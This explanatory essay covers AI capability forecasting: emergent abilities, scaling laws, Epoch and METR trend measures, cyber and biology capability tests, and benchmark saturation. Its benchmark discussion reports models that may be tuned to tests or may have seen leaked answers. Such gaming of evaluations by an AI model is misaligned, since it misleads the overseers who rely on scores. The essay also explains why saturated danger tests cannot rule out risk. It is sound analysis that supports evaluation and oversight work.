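The Chinese company DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning could teach reasoning without worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, which was trained from a pretrained model with rewards for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek did not reward length or self-correction. During training, the model's accuracy on a competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands, and it began to revisit earlier steps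 and try other approaches. DeepSeek had planned to improve the model's reasoning but had not planned these habits.

Later work made the discovery look less significant. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the pretrained model behind R1-Zero sometimes corrected itself before it had received any rewards. Reinforcement learning may therefore have mostly strengthened an existing habit, which fits the earlier point that it can reward only what a model sometimes does. The paper also found a flaw in the training formula that makes wrong answers grow longer. DeepSeek itself went on to train for the habit deliberately, in the same paper that introduced R1-Zero. For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it gathered thousands of long worked examples, some by asking models for answers with reflection and verification.

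Only the French translation seems to have surprised the researchers who found it. In the other cases, researchers suspected an ability and designed an experiment to test for it, though they could not have predicted how well it would work. Within a year and a half, the same researchers or others had trained models for each ability. An ability can therefore be emergent in one model and planned in the next. People also wanted these abilities, so somebody had a reason to look for them. A harmful ability may go unnoticed for longer if nobody suspects it.

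### Protection before evidence

Holders of the emergent view conclude that safety tests measure only the abilities someone thought to test, and can understate those if the tester doesn't know how best to prompt the model. A tester using ordinary prompts would have found less than a third of PaLM's ability at those mathematics problems. If the test had been about planning an attack, the safety report would have badly understated the model's ability, and no one would have known until somebody tried a different prompt on the same model.

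People can't prepare specifically for an ability that nobody suspects, so those who hold this view favour precautions that work whichever ability appears. For example, a developer can give agents few permissions, keep them off the open internet and release a new model to a small group first. Pachocki argues more generally that companies must scale up no faster than their confidence in safety allows.

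It is hard to say when such precautions are enough. If a clean test result gives no reassurance, no result can justify relaxing them, and a company that followed this reasoning strictly would never release anything. Pachocki does not go that far, and thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. Kahn calls this argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The emergent view also raises a practical problem, since a model built for defence may have dangerous abilities that nobody has found.

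### Engines that nobody understood

Engineers and doctors have often used things safely without fully understanding them. Steam engines worked long before anyone could explain why, as Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* notes, and the effort to explain them led to thermodynamics. Doctors use general anaesthesia every day, though they still cannot fully explain it. A critic of the emergent view can argue that a good safety record matters more than a theory.

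People who hold this view can reply that a safety record is useful only while the technology and its use stay much the same. An anaesthetist gives a familiar drug in a measured dose for one purpose. AI companies replace their models every few months, and customers connect them to new tools and try them on untested tasks. Steam engine boilers exploded for decades, and engineers learned to prevent explosions partly by studying them. Those explosions harmed the people nearby, whereas a catastrophe on the scale that worries governments might do too much damage for anyone to learn that way. The reply is convincing for the worst risks, but trial and error is usually good enough for a chatbot that drafts letters.

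The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of seeing how AI models reach their conclusions. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of models (interpretability) at Google DeepMind, answered that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. The book's supplement describes both statements and offers a guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it needs to be. Every leading AI company now has a team working on the problem, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

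These researchers have had some successes. The laboratory Transluce studied why a small model from Meta answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Some of the strongest activity inside the network was associated with dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. When Transluce suppressed that activity, the model gave the right answer.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, claims that networks may be much easier to read than his field has assumed. In one of his examples, researchers had long thought a unit in an image-recognition network responded to an odd mixture of cats and cars, but he believes it detects V-shaped things. Hyperdimensional warns that he may well be wrong, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, thinks people at first made too much of the claim, though he still calls it excellent news. If the claim holds up, developers might be able to search a finished model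 for dangerous abilities before anyone used it. Those abilities would still be unplanned, but developers could get some warning of ones nobody had thought to test for.

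## The view that overall progress is predictable but specific abilities are not

A third view, which accepts part of each of the others, is that a developer can forecast fairly well how much better its next model will be overall but can say little about which new things that model will do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) set out this view in detail in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They worked at Anthropic, which was training such models.

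Ganguli and colleagues count two things as overall progress: the smooth fall in loss that scaling laws describe, and the tendency of models with lower loss to do better on many tasks. The relationship between loss and task performance is less exact than the scaling law, so a developer can predict loss precisely but average ability only roughly. Ganguli and colleagues add that neither pattern implies smooth improvement on any particular task. Overall progress in this sense also leaves out tasks that nobody measures.

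### How an average can hide its parts

Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting AI progress to predicting the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. In an invented example of how this works for AI, a company tests five successive models on five tasks, and each model scores either 0% or 100% on each task.

| Task | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
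|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a letter | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Add up an invoice | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Write a sonnet | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Solve a chess puzzle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Find a fault in a program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **Average** | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

Anyone who has seen the first three averages can guess the fourth, but they can't tell that the fourth model will be the one to solve chess puzzles. The five abilities could appear one at a time in 120 different orders, and every order gives the same averages.

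The example is unrealistically tidy because exactly one ability arrives with each model. With many tasks, the average becomes smooth even if abilities arrive at random. Suppose each ability is equally likely to arrive with any of ten successive models, independently of the others. The expected average for the fifth model is 50 per cent, and the actual average will typically differ from that by about

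50 ÷ √*n* percentage points,

where *n* is the number of tasks. That is 5 points for 100 tasks and half a point for 10,000. For a single task it is 50 points, because the score is either 0 or 100 and a forecast of 50 is always badly wrong.

This works only if models gain abilities more or less separately. If half the tasks depended on one skill, such as following long instructions, models would improve on all of them at once and the average would jump too.

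### Jumps, hidden uses and odd answers

The clearest jump Ganguli and colleagues describe is in three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the full model with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Google DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and the full model with 280 billion scored 60 per cent.

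These abilities are emergent (abrupt), but the models differ greatly in size. The full GPT-3 is about thirteen times as large as the version that scored 8 per cent, and models of intermediate size might have shown a steep climb. Ganguli and colleagues also say that, in their experience, abrupt jumps occur in only a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

Other surprises don't require a jump in ability. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone asks for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any topic, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

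Ganguli and colleagues tested whether language models could predict who would reoffend, using records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Their largest model was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, a risk score designed for the purpose. When the prompt included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The researchers think nobody should use language models for this, and they chose the task to show that a harmful ability can develop without anyone noticing. Accuracy had improved with model size, so a forecaster could have seen a trend, but only if they had thought to test for it.

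A model's answers are also hard to predict, even when the question is fixed. When the researchers asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems and got some of the details wrong. But some harms follow a trend as reliably as useful skills do. The amount of rude or disrespectful language rose smoothly with model size.

### Why predictability attracts investment

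Most speculative research has an uncertain cost and return. Scaling laws reduce both uncertainties, which makes it easier to persuade a large institution to pay for a bigger model. Ganguli and colleagues tested language models on predicting people's film ratings, a task the models were not trained for. The typical error fell from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest, while the best specialised system achieved 0.82. They estimated from this trend that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters, more than 4,500 times as many as GPT-3, to match the specialised system. A company could use that estimate to decide against building a larger language model for this purpose.

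A steeper trend would have justified the investment. Either way, the company would not have learned what else such a large model could do. Ganguli and colleagues think this combination of predictable progress and unpredictable abilities is dangerous because a company can budget for the expected gains but cannot estimate the harm from an ability nobody has thought of.

Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a policy memo based on the paper, lists ten models of roughly GPT-3's size or larger that developers announced between May 2020 and January 2022. They came from the United States, China, South Korea, Israel and Britain. The list fits the argument, although other companies may have wanted to copy GPT-3's success. Ganguli and colleagues also mention prestige and scientific curiosity as motives.

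They also worried that few outsiders could check the results. The computing power used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in a decade, and universities' share of such work had fallen sharply. They therefore recommended subsidising computing power for academics. They also recommended studying whether any signs precede an abrupt jump in ability, and doing more red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave badly.

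### Bowman's "mystery box"

Soon after the release of GPT-4, Bowman (2023) gave a shorter version of the view in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*. He pointed out that OpenAI's first three GPT models had almost the same design, but that training GPT-3 took about 20,000 times as much computation as training the first. OpenAI had also predicted an overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together used about 0.1 per cent of GPT-4's resources.

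Bowman described a company that trains a larger model as "buying a mystery box". The company can be confident that it will get valuable new abilities, but not which ones they will be or what it will have to do to release them responsibly. His evidence included BIG-Bench, a collection of 202 language tasks. Overall performance improved as models grew, but performance on individual tasks could rise gradually, jump, stay level, fall or fluctuate. Bowman also cited GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which is weaker evidence because GPT-3's developers had expected it.

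Bowman wrote that models improve with investment "even without targeted innovation". This describes the period up to GPT-4 better than the years since, when more of the improvement has come from post-training. A company that has paid for thousands of mathematics training environments can predict at least that its model will get better at mathematics.

### Four paths to 2030

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues also write that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, but they are more cautious about the overall trend. Their report uses four scenarios, each with a historical comparison, from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

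| Progress | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, whose speed rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off |
| Slows | Work as useful assistants that can use a computer and the web | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Continues | Do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
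| Accelerates | Match or surpass people at mental work, but mostly not at physical work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues consider all four plausible and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. Progress could accelerate if AI systems began to speed up AI research. In a pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20 per cent that progress like that of 2018 to 2024 would soon take only two years. Superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8 per cent.

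A range from stagnation to human-level work is too wide to count as a prediction in the usual sense. A developer may be able to use scaling laws to predict the loss of its next training run, but a government planning for 2030 has much less information to work with.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts early may commit itself to useless or harmful measures, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

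Some existing rules show the danger of acting early. They apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which was a reasonable guide when most improvement came from larger training runs. But they do not count the extra computing power that newer models use while answering.

The third view helps explain why the dilemma is hard to escape. Trends give early warning, but it is too general to use, and a specific warning may come only once a model has the ability in question.

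### A timetable and a reserve

People who hold this view conclude that governments and companies should use trends to plan the overall timetable and keep reserves for surprises. A regulator might use the expected growth of training runs to decide when to hire more testers and when to review its rules. It would also keep some staff and money unassigned so it could respond to an ability nobody had predicted.

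A rough calculation shows why the reserve should be flexible. Suppose models still lack 100 abilities, 5 of them dangerous, and the next model will gain 10 at random. It has about a 42 per cent chance of gaining at least one dangerous ability, but only a 10 per cent chance of gaining any particular one. A team that can respond to all five is therefore about four times as likely to be needed as a team trained for just one. Real dangerous abilities do not arrive at random, and nobody knows how many there are, so the exact figures mean little.

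The timetable is also uncertain, so Bengio and colleagues say that planning for several scenarios is essential. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives policymakers five, grouped by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. Scenarios with the same rate of progress can differ in other ways, such as how widely people use AI and how far countries cooperate.

### Will better methods remove the surprises?

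Some people expect AI development to become a normal branch of engineering, and they argue that specific abilities are unpredictable only for now. Researchers may find early signs of a jump in performance, or show that some jumps come from the way tests are scored. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are, and that nobody can yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

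Havlík gives a reason to doubt that specific abilities will become predictable. He compares neural networks to the weather, where tiny differences can have large effects. He cites an experiment in which changing one of a network's starting numbers by about one ten-billionth could affect the trained network as much as replacing all of them. But loss follows a smooth trend despite this sensitivity, and specific abilities might too. If networks with different starting numbers all learn to add at about the same size, forecasters can ignore those differences.

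A better reason for doubt is that a forecaster has to name an ability before predicting it. With better methods, forecasters might have predicted GPT-3's score at addition, because addition was an obvious thing to test. They would not have warned anyone about models being used to predict reoffending unless somebody had thought of that use.

### Can the overall trend break?

One objection to this view is that overall progress is also less predictable than it looks. Scaling laws have held across models whose sizes differ by a factor of a million, but Bengio and colleagues stress that these laws are patterns in past results and could fail for larger models. A scaling law can also hold without bringing the expected benefits. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved in line with scaling laws.

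A scaling law relates performance to resources rather than time, so a timetable also requires a forecast of how much companies will spend. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. If investors lost confidence, progress could slow sharply even if scaling laws still held.

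Better training methods add more uncertainty. Estimates of how much more efficiently developers use computing power each year range from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, the lower rate gives a 16-fold gain and the higher one almost 1,300-fold.

People who hold the third view can reply that planners would see from new test results that the trend had broken, and could revise their timetable. That works well if progress slows, since the main downside is having prepared too early. If progress speeds up, planners will have less time left to act once they are sure of it.

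## How fast capabilities improve and how long benchmarks last

Two measurements dominate the debate about whether AI progress is speeding up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before, though the size of the speedup differs between them. The time horizon has also become hard to calculate because the best models now pass most of METR's tests.

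### How the Epoch index works

A single benchmark is a poor way to compare GPT-4 with the newest models, because a test that suited GPT-4 is now too easy to separate the newest models, and one hard enough for them would have given GPT-4 a score near zero. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, therefore places scores from 41 benchmarks on a single scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method and suggests using it to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, which might follow if AI began to automate AI research.

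Each model has one number for its capability, *C*, and each benchmark has one for its difficulty, *D*. The expected score depends on the gap between them:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve, and *a* sets how steep the curve is for a given benchmark. If *a* is 1, the scores are:

| Capability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
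|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score (%) | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 | 98 |

Epoch has only the scores, so it estimates the model capabilities and test difficulties that fit them best. Suppose one model scores 50 per cent on an old test, which means its capability equals the test's difficulty. A second model scores 88 per cent on the old test and 27 per cent on a new one. Those scores put it two units above the old test and one unit below the new one, so the new test is three units harder. A third model scores 73 per cent on the new test, which puts it one unit above that test and therefore four units above the first model, even though the two never took the same test.

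The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes it by giving a score of 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. With data up to September 2026, Epoch put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024.

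OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The later starting date may explain most of the difference, because Epoch's scores also rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5, which scored 150, to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 thirteen months later.

### How METR measures a time horizon

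METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, uses a scale that is easier to picture. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures, this time with the length of the task as the difficulty:

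chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* sets the steepness of the curve, and *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance on a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on a sixteen-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon.

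A four-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people four hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The success rate is an average, and the odds vary widely from task to task. When GPT-5 attempted tasks close to its own horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, like a contractor on the first day, and METR thinks that someone who already knew the work would be quicker.

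Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that unreliability has been the main problem with these systems and that a graph based on that rate does not address it. METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. It does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

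Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. These objections matter more for the length of the horizon than for its growth. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, and the doubling time would not change. The doubling time would be wrong if the error were larger for long tasks, which is possible because METR estimated most of the long times rather than measuring them.

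### Seven months or 89 days

In the paper that introduced the measure, Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and calculated the trend again. These are the doubling times in days:

| Models included | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
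|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The choice matters because a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

In both columns, the average doubling time is longer when the earlier years are included, because progress was slower before 2024. Epoch AI found acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures, including its own index and METR's horizon. Of the descriptions it compared, the best fit across those three was one trend for older models and another for models trained to reason before answering. The reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Other curves fit almost as well, so Epoch cannot give a precise rate. The result still supports part of the planned view, because developers chose to train for reasoning. It also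 shows that the smooth overall trend can change slope when a new training method arrives.

The columns differ because the tasks changed while the models stayed the same. On the enlarged set, two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35 and 57 per cent shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55 per cent longer, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and that the new set is better overall.

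Later estimates lie between the extremes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80 per cent horizon, and Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the length of tasks was doubling roughly every four months. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut its estimated horizons for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Four months is a reasonable summary of the recent doubling time on tidy software tasks.

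A horizon that doubles every four months doubles three times a year, so with the Epoch index rising 15 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about five points. The index rises in a straight line while the horizon grows exponentially because each doubling adds about the same number of points.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

METR can measure a model's horizon well only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. On a hypothetical test of 31 tasks that each take a person eight hours, with *b* equal to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 21 tasks, one with a 64-hour horizon about 28, and one with a 128-hour horizon about 29. One lucky success or one faulty task is enough to hide the difference between the last two models, even though one horizon is twice as long as the other.

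The enlarged set contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has timed people on only five of them. The difficulty of measuring long horizons became obvious in February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

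Marcus replied that models still had plenty of room to improve on the tasks at higher standards of success. That is correct, and readers can keep using 80 per cent horizons for longer to compare strong models. But those horizons do not show the longest task that a model might occasionally complete, which matters if a single success would be dangerous.

METR published an updated time horizon plot on 20 November 2026, with a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment.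 When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This is consistent with Pachocki's remark that training improves measurable skills fastest. It also limits what planners can infer from the doubling time, because the trend describes the kind of work developers find easiest to train for.

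### The pace inside one company

METR also examined progress at Anthropic, including unreleased models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and relied heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

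The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and a figure of 1.4 if METR includes models from other developers. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports two possible reasons for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

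METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Cyberattack skills

AISI applies the time-horizon method to cybersecurity tasks, where the link to a catastrophic risk is more direct. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

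The November estimate of an eight-month doubling time implies 2.8-fold growth in a year, while the February estimate of 4.7 months implies 5.9-fold growth. A ministry that had planned its defences around the November estimate would have found in February that it had roughly half as much time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the February estimate was based on 80 per cent reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens might get further than the estimate suggests.

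### Benchmarks and real work

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the tasks AI can do in practice. He cites figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI, and says the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is widening.

OpenAI's figures support him on the length of tasks. Its November update gives four success rates for research tasks of two to four and four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to those rates gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and a little over two hours in October. On METR's tasks, a model tested in the spring already had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

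More surprisingly, the horizon grew from 50 minutes to just over two hours in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. But the same fit puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so reliable performance hardly improved. This agrees with Naam, who found that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly than forecast. These estimates are uncertain because the curve is fitted to only four numbers, the 80 per cent values lie well outside the range of the data, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

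Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index. This gives employers reason to be cautious about benchmark trends. People preparing for cyberattacks have less reason to discount those trends, because breaking into a computer often has a clear test of success, as the benchmark tasks do.

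### How a benchmark saturates

The logistic table above also shows why benchmarks wear out. Each column is one unit of capability above the one before. The middle steps raise the score by 23 points each, but the last two raise it by only 7 and 3. A model that goes from three units above the test's difficulty to four has improved as much as one that goes from zero to one, but its score rises only from 95 to 98 per cent, which is one or two more correct answers on a 50-question test.

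The bottom of the curve hides progress in the same way. A model that climbs from six units below the difficulty to three units below goes from 0.2 to 5 per cent. On a test of 43 problems, it would typically go from solving none to solving two. Three more units then take it to 50 per cent. People who watched only the score would think that progress had suddenly begun, although it had been steady throughout. (A scoring rule that gives no credit for partial success can add a jump of its own.)

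A benchmark with a steep curve saturates sooner, as Epoch AI notes, because a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. Its useful life also depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a model must gain 20 points on the Epoch index to raise its benchmark score from 12 to 88 per cent. The benchmark would last two and a half years if models gained 8 points a year, but 16 months if they gained 15.

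Faulty questions lower the maximum score. If one question in ten has a wrong answer in the key, a perfect model scores 90 per cent, and the last five scores in the table become 45, 66, 79, 86 and 88. A model stuck at 88 per cent would be limited by the test, but someone who did not know about the faults might conclude that it had reached the limit of its ability.

### Three short lives

| Benchmark | Early result | Later result | What complicates the comparison |
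|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | A different set-up gave 99.9% on the same day |
| SWE-bench Verified | Released in August 2024 | OpenAI stopped relying on it in February 2026 | Faulty tests and leaked problems |

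FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Most of the rise in Tier 4 scores came within a few months. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent in early 2026. By June, GPT-5.5 had reached about 75 per cent and Claude Fable 5 had reached 88 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6 per cent, later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

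Epoch's June 2026 correction, which dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, cannot account for the rise in Tier 4 scores from 5 to 97.6 per cent. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent would have meant solving about 9 per cent of the rest.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports Astra's scores with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can keep in view. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9 per cent with one that had features designed by OpenAI. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with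 earlier models, but the higher one is more relevant for judging danger, because a capable attacker would also build the best harness they could.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults from public software projects, each with tests that a repair must pass. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models most often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that repaired every fault correctly might score only about 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

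### What a high score can mean

A saturated benchmark may show that models have become better in general, that developers trained for that kind of test, or that the answers leaked into the training data. General progress should also raise scores on many unrelated tests, including ones written after the model's training ended. Targeted training should help with new questions of the same type but help much less with other tasks. If the answers leaked, the score should fall sharply on new questions, and the model may be able to recite a solution from memory.

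A score above a test's true ceiling is another warning sign. A model that scored well above 84 per cent on SWE-bench Verified would have passed many tests that reject correct repairs. It could have been lucky, but it had more likely seen the expected answers.

Leaks are a poor explanation for the mathematics results. The Decoder points out that an OpenAI model and Claude Mythos each solved a previously unsolved problem left by Paul Erdős, so there was no solution to leak. It is harder to tell whether the results come from general progress or targeted training. Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to train for with automatic checks, and the models' weak results on METR's judgment tasks suggest that much of the gain has been on tasks similar to those developers rewarded. But a rise across the 41 benchmarks in Epoch's index is too broad for one narrow training programme to explain.

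Both are most likely at work, in proportions that vary by subject. They are hard to separate, as the comparison between Anthropic and its competitors shows. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers, and after eleven weeks with internal data, METR could not say whether tuning to benchmarks was the reason.

### When a danger test saturates

A developer that tests for a dangerous ability usually hopes for a low score, which on a good test is evidence that the model lacks the ability. A high score is much harder to interpret. Suppose a 50-question test follows the logistic table, and a model becomes dangerous at three units above the test's difficulty. A model two units below that difficulty scores about 6, which is reassuring. A harmless model two units above it scores about 44, and a dangerous one four units above it scores about 49. If a few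 questions were faulty, testers could not tell the last two models apart. They can therefore no longer use a saturated test to rule out danger, although a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

Biology tests have already reached this point. Experts with a PhD or similar experience score 38 per cent on AISI's biology questions, and the leading models now score far higher. AISI notes that knowledge alone does not make a model as helpful in a laboratory as an experienced researcher, so it also tests whether models can write laboratory procedures and work out why an experiment failed. Models have improved considerably at those tasks too.

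Something similar has happened to tests of whether AI can speed up AI research. According to a thread that the user wunan shared on the forum LessWrong, all of Anthropic's tests for this ability were close to saturation and gave very little evidence against a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic also asked its staff how much AI helped them. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that this survey gave little information about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and poor framing. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

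Later figures show how much such surveys can differ from other evidence. By October, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, and productive employees may still have to wait for computing power or for experiments to finish. Even so, a safety decision based on the survey would look very different from one based on the benchmarks.

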